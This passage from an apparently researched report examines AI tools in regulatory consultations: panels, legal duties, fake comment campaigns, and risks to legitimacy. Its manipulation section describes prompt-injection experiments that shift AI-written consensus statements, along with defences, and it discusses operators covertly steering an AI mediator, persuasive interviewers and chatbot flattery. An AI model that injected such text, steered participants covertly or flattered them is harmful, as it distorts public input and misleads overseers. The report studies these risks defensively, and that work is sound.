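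The strongest arrangement makes the panel's result binding, but a regulator usually can't do this on its own. US courts generally do not let a federal agency hand its decision to an outside body unless Congress has allowed it, and British law also restricts officials from giving up a discretion that Parliament gave them. Parliament or Congress could authorise a binding panel, but would then have to decide what happens when the panel asks for something unlawful or unaffordable. More modestly, the regulator could promise to publish the panel's version as its draft rule, then consult on it normally. Weinberg suggests something similar for legislatures, where public recommendations would form the basis for future bills.

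Even a binding result covers only what the regulator controls. NICE judges treatments partly against a threshold, the amount the health service will normally pay for an extra year of healthy life. According to the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*, ministers opened a consultation in December 2025 on taking the power to set this threshold. The government argued that elected politicians should be accountable for a threshold that affects spending so much, and said that ministers would still have no power to direct the substance of NICE's guidance. If ministers took this power, a citizens' panel advising NICE on the threshold would be advising a body that no longer set it.

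### What earlier exercises changed

None of the following exercises had the power to bind a government:

| Exercise | Use of AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NICE Citizens Council, from 2002 | None | NICE adopted some of its advice and rejected some, then replaced it |
| vTaiwan on ride-hailing, 2015 | Polis grouped voters by opinion | New rules for app-based taxis in 2016 |
| Taiwan's assembly on online scams, 2024 | Automated moderator for small groups | A law on fraud, including scam advertising, later that year |
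| Engaged California on fire recovery, 2025 | Helped turn comments into options | An action plan and a published list of official responses |
| Waves in Camden, 2025–26 | Tested as a way to scale up deliberation | A report for the council's cabinet in July 2026 |
| Engaged California on AI, 2026 | Part of a programme that uses AI to analyse comments | A report in October 2026 to guide state policy |

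NICE's record is the most useful for a regulator because the agency wrote its response to its Citizens Council into a general statement of principles, so even people who disagree can see what it decided. The Council advised that a year of good health should count the same at any age, and NICE adopted that position. A majority of the Council also favoured a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes pay more to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE refused because the money would have to come from other patients' care.

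NICE said in 2014 that the Council's conclusions on fairness and efficiency would help it update this document, *Social Value Judgements*. The last report in the Council's published list dates from November 2015, and NICE replaced the document in 2020. Atkinson and Sheard write in *The public and patients* that NICE has "left this body behind" in favour of NICE Listens. A regulator can therefore end even an influential panel fairly quietly, unless the law requires one.

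vTaiwan was a project of civic-minded programmers who worked with the government. When Uber's arrival led to a dispute with taxi drivers, the project used Polis to find statements that both supporters and opponents of Uber could accept, such as requirements for insurance and registration. Officials, taxi groups and Uber then discussed them at a public meeting. Taiwan's 2016 rules allowed taxis to operate through apps under conditions close to those the participants had supported. The dispute continued all the same. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after the government raised fines for unlicensed drivers, and returned two months later with licensed rental-car companies. The process probably influenced the rules, but it did not remove the need to enforce them.

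Taiwan's 2024 assembly met just before the government finished a bill on fraud. Its members discussed the problem in groups of about ten on Stanford's online platform, which has an automated moderator, and strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for scams. The legislature passed a law with similar duties that July. But Taiwan had already introduced identity rules for online investment advertisements in 2023, so officials were moving in this direction before the assembly met. The assembly may have helped them go further or made the bill easier to pass.

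It is harder to show that the Los Angeles plan changed anything. Engaged California lists what officials did about each priority, a practice that other governments should copy. However, its entry on burying power lines cites an order that the governor signed in March 2025, the month the comments began and well before residents voted on the options. Several other entries describe emergency work that officials would surely have done anyway. The opinion article says the plan is "visibly shaping decisions", but later action that matches the plan is weak evidence of its influence when almost everyone wanted the same things from the start.

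Camden's findings have only recently reached the people who can act on them. The council scheduled them for its cabinet on 6 July and a scrutiny committee on 14 July, together with its view of what they mean for adult social care (Camden Council, *We Care*, 2026). Changes to care services usually take more than a few months, so even a sincere response may not be visible yet.

The California consultation on AI faces a different problem, because its influence is hard to separate from that of experts advising on the same policy. On 18 November 2026, a month after the public report, the governor released recommendations for independent testing of AI models and emergency powers to shut them down. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations came from work under a September executive order, on which a group of experts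 advised. They overlap with what residents had asked for, which was accountability and safety rules. To show that the public made a difference, the state would have to identify a recommendation that the experts added, changed or dropped because of what residents said.

### An agent for each stakeholder group

The design by Hofweber and colleagues would change the regulator's procedure more than any of these exercises. It gives each stakeholder group its own AI agent and uses the agents' preferences in forming a recommendation.

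Each agent learns its group's preferences from members' answers, which can be yes-or-no choices, rankings or something more detailed. The system then combines the groups' preferences under an explicit aggregation rule, chosen to match the value the decision is supposed to serve. It uses the result, along with the known facts and legal limits, to produce a recommendation. The regulator would still be free to reject it, but might have to publish its reasons.

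Two features go beyond the tools that regulators use now. The public could inspect the agents and the aggregation rule, and stakeholders could check whether the system had counted their preferences. The system could also rerun an old decision when the facts or the intended value changed. If half the shops stopped selling prepaid bus cards, the system would alert the regulator that the rule might no longer be justified. Today, somebody usually has to organise a campaign to reopen a rule, which favours groups with money and staff.

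The alert is probably the most practical part of the proposal, and it would leave little judgement to software. A regulator could attach a list of conditions to any rule and check them every year. In most cases, the regulator would still have to consult again before changing the rule.

The explanation would be less complete than it looks, because the result can depend on how the regulator groups people. Suppose the bus regulator creates five agents, for bus companies, drivers, commuters, older passengers and people at risk of domestic violence. The first three favour ending cash and the last two oppose it, so a vote among the agents ends 3 to 2. If the regulator instead treats companies and drivers as one group, "the bus industry", the vote is tied 2 to 2, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The regulator could weight the agents by the number of people they represent, but commuters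 would then decide almost everything.

Each agent also has to reduce its group's views to one position. Some drivers might want to stop carrying cash because they fear robbery, while others worry about leaving cash-paying passengers at the stop. If the "drivers" agent reports only the average, it leaves this disagreement out of the aggregation. And if the agent is a large language model, the public can see how the system combined its answer with the others but may not be able to see how the agent reached that answer.

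Somebody also has to choose the value that determines the aggregation rule, and as the example of the polluting plants showed, this choice can matter more than all the preferences the agents collect. A citizens' panel could be well suited to making the choice before anyone knows which option each rule favours, because it requires judgement about a general principle and is made only once per decision.

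### Where values enter a regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different division of labour for regulating AI, which they call regulatory markets. To draw on private technical skill, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper or more effective methods. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

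If the government regulated bus payments this way, it might require that boarding take less than six seconds on average and that no more than one passenger in 10,000 be unable to travel because of how they pay. One private regulator might require card machines with a cash backup, and another might require prepaid cards.

Public deliberation would do the most good in setting the two targets, because they involve the main choice about values. But the private regulators would make smaller value choices whenever they measured the outcomes. Ruth's sister can pay by card and so counts as able to travel, even if paying by card puts her in danger. A private regulator that counted her as unable to travel would impose higher costs on its customers, who could move to a more lenient competitor. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this race to the bottom. A public panel could help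 by reviewing the definitions whenever a licence came up for renewal.

In the stakeholder-agent design, by contrast, people's preferences enter every decision. This gives the public more chances to influence the details, but requires much more from them. A market needs less public input because its targets are set in advance, although a mistake in a target then affects every company and every private regulator.

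California is building something like part of a regulatory market. Random Lengths News reports that one recently signed law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November recommendations, on which Hadfield and other experts advised, would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. The public consultation supports the general idea of holding companies accountable, but it does not settle how much risk a model may pose before it fails a test, which is the kind of number a regulatory market depends on.

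### What the law already requires

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, accept public comments, and explain the basis of the final version. Courts have read this as a duty to respond to significant comments, roughly those that raise a point that, if correct, could require a change to the rule. How many people make the point is mostly irrelevant. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to properly answer one objection about what would happen if some states dropped out of the plan.

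This makes losing an objection a legal risk as well as unfair. If a US transport agency's software filed Ruth's comment under "passengers who rely on cash" and the agency replied only about travel cards for pensioners, she could argue that nobody had answered her. A statement that 90% of a panel endorsed would not make up for the missing reply. An agency that uses AI to sort comments therefore needs to search separately for arguments that call for a reply, however rare.

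The law also limits which values an agency may consider. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the EPA may not consider costs when setting national air-quality standards. If a citizens' panel recommended a looser standard to save money, the agency could not lawfully follow that recommendation. A panel that gives a federal agency collective advice may also count as an advisory committee, which needs a charter, a balanced membership and, usually, open meetings.

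Under the British government's Consultation Principles, which have no legal force, departments should consult for a proportionate time, give people enough information and publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay. The courts impose firmer duties. When a public body consults, it must do so while its plans are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent reply, allow enough time and conscientiously take the responses into account. These duties are known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014.

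An official can probably meet the last duty with the help of a summary, since ministers have always relied on civil servants to read for them. But if the summary omits a respondent's main point, that respondent could argue that nobody conscientiously considered it. A panel should fit the first duty well if it meets before the regulator drafts its rule, but less well if it meets after a minister has announced the end of cash, whatever technology it uses.

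The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category called "administration of justice and democratic processes". The part on democratic processes covers only systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. An AI mediator that a city used to shift opinion before a referendum could therefore fall into this category, but a tool that sorts comments on a draft bus rule normally would not, even though a regulation can affect people's lives as much as a local referendum does.

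Other parts of the Act can still apply. People generally must be told when they are talking to an AI system, which would cover an AI interviewer. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest generally has to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. That could cover a published group statement. Neither duty requires the software to represent a minority accurately.

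### Whether agencies can manage it

The law leaves most quality control to the agencies. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that they are not ready for it. He says the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but the staff, purchasing rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks needed to govern them are "deeply inadequate".

Weinberg describes how buying a system can go wrong. An agency with few technical staff writes a loose specification, which the supplier interprets generously. The contract contains promises that nobody can enforce in practice, and the agency gives up its right to audit the software or exercises it badly. Weinberg adds that there is no established international standard for AI tools used in deliberation, whereas election technology has monitoring norms.

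This is an informed argument rather than a survey of agencies, so it does not show how common the problem is. Capacity seems to vary between agencies. The British government's own teams built Consult and CAT and published detailed evaluations, including some unflattering results, but a small transport regulator would find both tasks much harder.

Weinberg would require suppliers to prove, through independent tests, that their software preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as people do. A tool that failed would be ineligible for public deliberation. He also wants organisers to return AI-written summaries to participants for correction before decision-makers see them. Both proposals are meant to keep objections from being lost. The tests need a good human comparison, because tired analysts also overlook things. Participant review takes time, and a regulator with a deadline may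 be tempted to skip it.

When software can get through 50,000 comments in two hours, an agency can easily consult on more questions than it has time to consider properly. This could worsen an existing problem. Weinberg lists an opaque or missing official response among the recurrent criticisms of public participation, and warns that people lose trust when they can't see how anyone used their input. The cost of a consultation used to discourage agencies from running one just for show. AI lowers that cost, but does much less to reduce the effort of the residents who write the comments and attend the sessions.

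Before the consultation opens, the bus regulator could reduce this risk by publishing which parts of the rule it is still willing to change, naming the official who will respond and setting a date for the response. Afterwards, it would report whether it had accepted each of the panel's recommendations in full, in part or not at all, and show the wording that changed. It would list separately anything it had already decided to do.

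## Manipulation of the process

People have more reason to rig a consultation when the regulator has promised to follow the results or explain why it hasn't. Participants can overstate their views, campaigns can invent participants, and anyone can submit text meant to misdirect the software. The organisation that runs the software can also steer all the participants at once. Independent auditors can catch some of this, but checking for forged comments won't show whether an interviewer is biased.

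### Participants who exaggerate

Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, people may submit any ranking, and at least three options can win. The rule is open to manipulation if, for some set of true rankings, one person could get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else submits their true one. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every such rule is open to manipulation unless it always picks one particular person's favourite.

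Gibbard's version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any procedure that leaves nothing to chance, including one where people submit written opinions instead of ballots. If at least three results are possible and no single person controls the result, somebody will sometimes do better by adapting what they write to what they expect from others.

For example, suppose a system reads five residents' opinions about cash on buses and predicts how each would rank four drafts. It gives a draft 3 points for each predicted first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for each last. Nadia and Tom would actually rank the drafts A, C, B, D. Grace and Owen would rank them B, C, D, A, and Ruth would rank them C, B, D, A.

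| Draft | Points if Grace is honest | Points if Grace exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A: End cash, with free cards for pensioners | 6 | 7 |
| B: Keep cash on every route | 10 | 10 |
| C: End cash once shops sell prepaid cards | 11 | 9 |
| D: Try card-only buses on one route | 3 | 4 |

C wins if Grace writes that she wants to keep cash but could live with prepaid cards. If she instead calls prepaid cards an insult and the worst idea of all, the system predicts that she would rank C last, and her favourite wins.

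The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, can also be manipulated. In the earlier example with seven people, A won, although two people ranked the statements B, C, A. If those two had ranked C first instead of their true preference, C would have beaten both A and B 4 to 3, and they would have got their second choice instead of their last.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. Grace has to guess what the others think and how the model will interpret what she writes, which is hard when everybody writes in private. An organised group with a recent opinion poll could guess much better. In the Habermas Machine, participants also rank the statements that win the simulated election, so a false opinion mainly affects which drafts they see.

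A regulator that asks for a number on a single scale, such as a fare or an emission limit, can remove the incentive to exaggerate by taking the middle answer. Suppose five people say that cash payments are worth 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds of extra waiting at each stop. The average is 13 and the middle answer is 10. If the last person claims 300 instead, the average rises to 67 but the middle answer stays at 10. Nobody has a reason to lie as long as everyone prefers a result closer to their own figure. This method does not work for a choice between four different drafts.

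An auditor could measure how vulnerable a consultation is to manipulation by changing one person's opinion at a time and counting how often the winner changes. Comparing predicted rankings with people's later votes would catch participants who misstated their views but then voted sincerely. But no audit can distinguish Grace from someone who sincerely thinks prepaid cards are the worst option. Giving less weight to strong language would be a bad solution, because it would also give less weight to the people with the most to fear.

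### Letters from people who didn't write them

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments on the repeal, and an investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

Both supporters and opponents of repealing the FCC's net neutrality rules submitted fake comments. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of them. It hired marketing firms to sign people up with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms made up the responses, Common Dreams (2021) reported. These comments used real people's names without their consent, though the attorney general did not find that the companies funding the campaign had broken New York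 law, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. On the other side, one college student submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier said at the time that investigators had caught this fraud because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments in bulk (Schneier, 2021). A case from Southern California shows how hard it has since become to judge mass comments. In June 2025 the board of the region's air-pollution regulator voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on gas heaters and, by its staff's estimate, prevented about 2,500 early deaths. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) revealed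 that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform.

Some of the emails looked suspicious. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied. Two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Even if those five were typical, the sample is so small that anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the letters could have been unauthorised, so the agency was right to call the check inconclusive.

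CiviClick denies that AI wrote the letters and suggests that people forgot sending them. It is also unclear whether the letters decided the vote. Insiders told the newspaper that the letters almost certainly influenced it. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about cost, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

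Similar cases have followed. A Bay Area air regulator received letters through another platform that advertises AI, and ten people denied writing the ones sent in their names. More than 12,000 comments to the US Labor Department supporting riskier retirement investments followed five templates, and some carried the names of dead people, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, which relayed a Bloomberg investigation.

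None of these reports proves that AI wrote a forged letter, and someone could easily have written five templates without it. Forgery is a separate problem from AI authorship, and a more serious one. A British service called Objector.ai, for example, uses AI to write objections to planning applications for residents who want to object.

### Why numbers still matter

Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, but large numbers can still impress board members and journalists. Until September 2026, anybody who attached a file to a comment on the federal website Regulations.gov could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that figure to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they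 raised one count from 310 to more than a million. News reports had said that a controversial research-funding rule received 500,000 comments, when the true number was about 164,000.

AI tools can give fake participants influence in less obvious ways. A sense-making tool that reports how common each theme is will overstate the themes that fake participants raise. If a slate has room for five statements and 250 fake participants join 1,000 real people, the fake ones make up a fifth of the participants and are entitled to one of the statements.

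Polis might be even easier to exploit, because its formula lets a small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly. In the earlier example with 100 people, the proposal to sell prepaid cards for cash scored 0.42 and the proposal to end cash payments scored 0.09. Suppose somebody adds 20 fake accounts that all reject the prepaid cards and support ending cash payments. If the software treats them as a third group, the score for prepaid cards falls to about 0.02, while the score for ending cash payments barely changes. The most divisive proposal would then rank first, even though the fake accounts make up only one-sixth of the total.

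### Checking that participants are real

An identity check requires commenters to prove who they are, perhaps by logging in with a government account or entering a code that the regulator mails to their home. This would stop most comments forged in other people's names. But it would also create a database that links named people to their political views. That database could leak, and the risk could discourage people from commenting.

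Identity checks also keep some real people out. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, notes that online comments opened consultations to carers, shift workers and disabled people. She suggests asking for something as simple as a postcode. This protects privacy, but a forger can easily make one up. A woman hiding from her husband might have no address she could safely give. An independent body could check people's identities and give them anonymous single-use codes, so that the regulator sees a valid code but no name, though that body would still hold the sensitive list of identities.

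Another defence is to limit each person to one contribution. Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, calls this an obvious way to stop flooding. It requires some kind of identity check, because otherwise one person can open many accounts, and this raises the same privacy problem. Limiting each device instead would shut out people who share a computer at home or use one at a library. A limit can also stop people from adding points they think of later. The regulator could avoid that by counting each person once but reading everything they send, which would also help a US agency meet its duty to answer significant comments.

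Random selection makes flooding pointless, because a campaign can't choose whom the regulator invites, though a panel member could still paste in a campaign's text. The organisers need a register of addresses or phone numbers, and must keep the chosen names private so that lobbyists can't target them. People who aren't selected lose the chance to take part, unless the regulator also invites open comments and doesn't treat the number of comments as a measure of support.

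California's new law, SB 1159, bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency, and lets agencies use tools to check for AI (the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, and people may still use AI to help write their own submissions as long as they participate at an ordinary human rate (Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments*, 2026). That seems the right distinction, but a forger who uses a template and a list of names instead of AI would not break this ban.

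The best audit traces who submitted the comments and who paid for them. According to the New York Office of the Attorney General's *Fake Comments*, the office's net neutrality investigation drew on internal emails, bank records and invoices. An auditor without the legal power to obtain such records can look for shared sender addresses and suspicious timing, then phone a large sample of the supposed authors. Auditors who only read the comments will miss well-written forgeries, and software that detects AI writing could wrongly flag an honest resident who used a chatbot to fix her grammar. These audits also wouldn't count a campaign as fraudulent if it persuaded 20,000 real people to send a letter, since that is ordinary politics.

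### Text that misdirects the software

A real, registered participant can also submit a prompt injection, text that diverts a language model from its task. Public deliberation is unusually exposed to this because it has to accept text from strangers. Gudiño-Rosero tested this risk in another chapter of his 2026 thesis, based on work with Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo.

The researchers took 62 yes-or-no policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments and the opinions small groups of participants had written about each. They had seven fairly small language models write a consensus statement from each group's opinions. Then they replaced one opinion with misdirecting text, using up to 80 variants, and had the models write the statement again. Another model judged whether each statement agreed with the policy, disagreed with it or was ambiguous. The researchers kept only cases where the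 original statement matched the group's majority view, which left 35,521 pairs of statements to compare.

Results shifted most when the original statement was ambiguous, as it often is when a group is evenly divided. Text pushing for agreement turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had originally expressed disagreement. Text pushing the other way turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones into disagreement. All seven models were more vulnerable in ambiguous cases. In nearly all of them, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties. Text that resembled ordinary persuasion, such as an emotional appeal, had less effect than text that addressed the software.

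These figures probably overstate the effect of the wording. Overwriting an opinion removes a real participant's view from a group of about five, which alone could change a close result. The experiment also ended once the statement was generated, whereas in the full Habermas Machine procedure participants would have seen the distorted statement, criticised it and voted on it.

The researchers then tested defences on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, adding each to the ones before:

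| Defences in use | Share of results that shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspicious text | 47.7% |
| Software also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the misdirecting texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet almost half of the results still shifted. The model never saw the deleted texts, so they can't explain most of those shifts. Such a small model is probably bad at identifying the majority opinion, which would explain why training it to count helped so much. Larger models might do better without special training, but the study did not test them.

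The full set of defences also changed about 15% of results when there was no attack. Because the defences reduce comments to a position and a list of reasons, the deliberation could lose Ruth's sentence about her sister, and a model trained to follow the majority is less likely to include it. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that structured summaries can lose nuance and warns that attackers can study any published detector and learn to avoid it.

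An auditor could look for successful attacks by removing one contribution at a time and running the system again. If removing a contribution changes the result, a person should read that contribution. In a group split 3 to 2, though, an honest opinion can also decide the result, so the test would flag many honest participants. Planting harmless test attacks before a consultation opens would show whether the system resists known methods, but not whether it would resist new ones. An audit that checks only the finished statements could miss an attack, because a distorted statement may read as smoothly as an accurate one.

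### Control by the agency or its supplier

The organisation that runs the mediator can manipulate it most easily. Suppose the bus regulator secretly instructs the mediator to write only drafts that end cash payments. Even if participants rank the drafts freely and the software counts their votes correctly, a proposal to keep cash cannot win.

The choice of supplier can also decide the result. A company that sells card machines would be a poor choice to run this consultation, even if its software were excellent, because it has a financial interest in the outcome. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries about suppliers' leverage over governments and about sudden changes to their models. If a supplier updated its model halfway through the consultation, the system might treat identical comments from March and April differently without anyone intending it.

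Design decisions made in good faith also influence the process. Zaghouani summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data and the goal it optimises both build in a view of what deliberation is for. The agency can also shape the result by choosing the question, before any software runs.

### Persuasion in a private interview

The AI systems that write values cards or prepare delegates interview people one-on-one, where no other participant can object. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much a private conversation with AI can change people's views. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again.

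AI moved participants about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters moved them 8.3 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had paid time to prepare. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems' main advantage was quantity. They wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human message length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. A regulator could impose the same limits on an AI interviewer, but it would still be as persuasive as a trained debater. Checking its facts wouldn't solve the problem either. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones,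 and an interviewer could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present.

The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. That is good news for public opinion in general, but it does little to protect a consultation, because a regulator records what people think when they respond.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to argue for an assigned side in one-to-one conversations with paid participants. A mediator, by contrast, is supposed to represent several people's opinions, and everyone in the group can read and reject what it writes. DeepMind's own test of whether the Habermas Machine nudged people was inconclusive. The experiments therefore show what an operator could achieve by secretly giving an AI interviewer a side, not what an honest mediator does.

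### Flattery

An interviewer can also distort people's views by agreeing with them. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to like praise and agreement, so chatbots often flatter them. If an interviewer tells Nadia that ending cash is sensible and Grace that keeping it is essential, both may become more certain and less willing to compromise. Similarly, a mediator that chooses the statements it predicts people will endorse may favor one that praises the group's thoughtfulness, even if the praise adds nothing.

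Flattery also makes participants' satisfaction less useful as evidence, because people can like a conversation that is steering them. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. AI increased donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, and participants found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to.

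### What an auditor would need

Each kind of control by an agency or supplier calls for its own test:

| Manipulation | Audit that could detect it | Audit that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Inspect the live system and give it opposite opinions to see if it treats them alike | Check that it counted the votes correctly |
| A supplier's conflict of interest | Examine ownership and contracts, and compare results with a rival's model | Test only whether the software works |
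| A change of model | Run the same test opinions every week | Test once before launch |
| A slanted question | Give random halves of the participants different wordings | Test only the software |
| Persuasion | Compare interviewed people with a random group who had no interview | Check only for false claims |
| Flattery | Send in test participants who express opposite views | Ask participants if they were satisfied |

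Even the better audits have limits. Comparing people who were interviewed with people who were not would show that the interviewer moved opinion, but not whether it did so with good arguments. An agency could also show the auditor a clean version of the system and use a different one with the public.

California's new laws require audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An AI mediator could comply fully and still favour the agency's draft.

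To catch a switch, the auditor would have to choose real sessions at random and read the complete record, including the instructions that participants never saw. Some of those records would contain accounts like Ruth's, so the regulator would have to tell people before the interview that an auditor might read what they say. Some would then say less, and those with the most sensitive reasons would probably hold back the most.

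## Whether the results are legitimate

Suppose the bus regulator follows its panel's advice and ends cash payments once enough shops sell prepaid cards. Ruth, who wanted to keep cash on every route, has lost. She might accept the rule because the panel heard her out, or just because she is tired of arguing. She might also reject it even though the regulator did everything properly. Surveys and experiments can show whether people accept a result, but not whether they have good reason to. That depends on how the regulator reached the result and who had power over the process.

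A regulator should care about both whether people accept a rule and whether the rule is fair. A rule that most people reject is hard to enforce, but people sometimes accept an unfair rule because they don't know how officials made it.

### What people want from AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, an organisation that studies public input into AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It asked what kind of assistance they would want with decisions in several areas of civic life. More people chose AI than chose humans in all of them, though AI never got a majority:

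| Area | Chose AI assistance | Chose human assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Everyday administrative decisions | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Online content rules | 40.9% | 22.2% |

People preferred AI that helps them decide to AI that decides for them, so the wording matters here. When CIP asked how they would most like community decisions handled, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, which is roughly what a regulator does.

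While 38.0% of respondents thought AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on the result. About a quarter would let an AI represent their arguments, and only 9.5% would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place.

The participants came from Prolific, and 67% were under 35. They were also more urban and more used to the internet than the general population, and CIP warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Some questions make AI look more attractive than other questions would. For example, 77.2% said a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to take part, but they might have been just as pleased with a report written by a person. And 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would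 not change anything, a problem that a better report can't fix.

### Why AI puts some people off

A German experiment found a less favourable attitude. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people whose age, gender, region and education matched the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. An AI did the task in three of the descriptions and a human did it in the other three. After each one, people said how interested they would be in taking part in such a session and judged its quality by responding to statements such as "I trust this process".

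The study assigned tasks to AI at random, so the difference in the answers shows the effect of mentioning AI. Interest fell by 0.30 points and the quality rating by 0.29, which are small effects of about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). People were especially reluctant to let AI summarise contributions, organise arguments or aggregate opinions, which researchers consider the most promising tasks. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking.

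The two studies are compatible, mainly because they asked about different things. CIP asked about help for people who then make up their own minds. In the German experiment, the AI worked on the discussion itself, so it could affect what other people heard of someone's opinion. A resident can reasonably want software to explain a draft rule to her and still oppose having it summarise her objection for the regulator.

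The samples also matter. By the German study's estimates, someone whose views of AI's benefits, risks and potential for human qualities such as humour were one standard deviation more favourable than average would show no penalty. CIP's young internet users may include many such people. Counting preferences can also give a different result from averaging ratings. If 47 people slightly prefer AI and 36 strongly prefer humans, more people prefer AI, but its average rating is lower.

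Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that their results may also look worse for AI than DeepMind's because their respondents only read about AI, whereas DeepMind's participants used it. Using it may have won some of them over. But people invited by a regulator must decide whether to take part before they have tried the system. If sceptics decline, the final survey will miss them, and high satisfaction among participants will be weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

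The usual quotas for education and income might not prevent a panel from having too few AI sceptics, because attitudes to AI don't follow those divides. This could directly bias the result on the bus rule, since people who distrust digital systems probably also value cash more. The regulator could offer everyone the option of a version with human facilitators, and ask participants in both versions about their attitudes to AI to see who was missing.

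### Accepting a decision after losing

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they wanted a different one. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other participants increases it. They recruited 181 people on Prolific and randomly varied whether each person had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI and whether they explored a display of other people's views.

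The display showed earlier interviewees as figures on a chart, placed by how strongly a language model predicted they would support a proposal on pay or hiring. Users had to open the profiles of three people with different positions, and could listen to recordings of them describing their lives. They then saw the majority decision. Everyone in the experiment saw decisions that went against their stated preferences.

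People who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more, and thought other participants were more rational. The display did not consistently make them more willing to engage with those participants, partly because it sometimes drew attention to how divided the group was.

People can reasonably accept a decision they opposed after learning that the other side has serious reasons. But Fulay and colleagues varied what people saw, not how well the decision was made. The same recordings might have made people more willing to accept a decision based on a miscounted vote. A regulator that only wanted less opposition could use such recordings to get it, so a rise in perceived legitimacy is not enough to justify a process.

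### What citizens hand over to software

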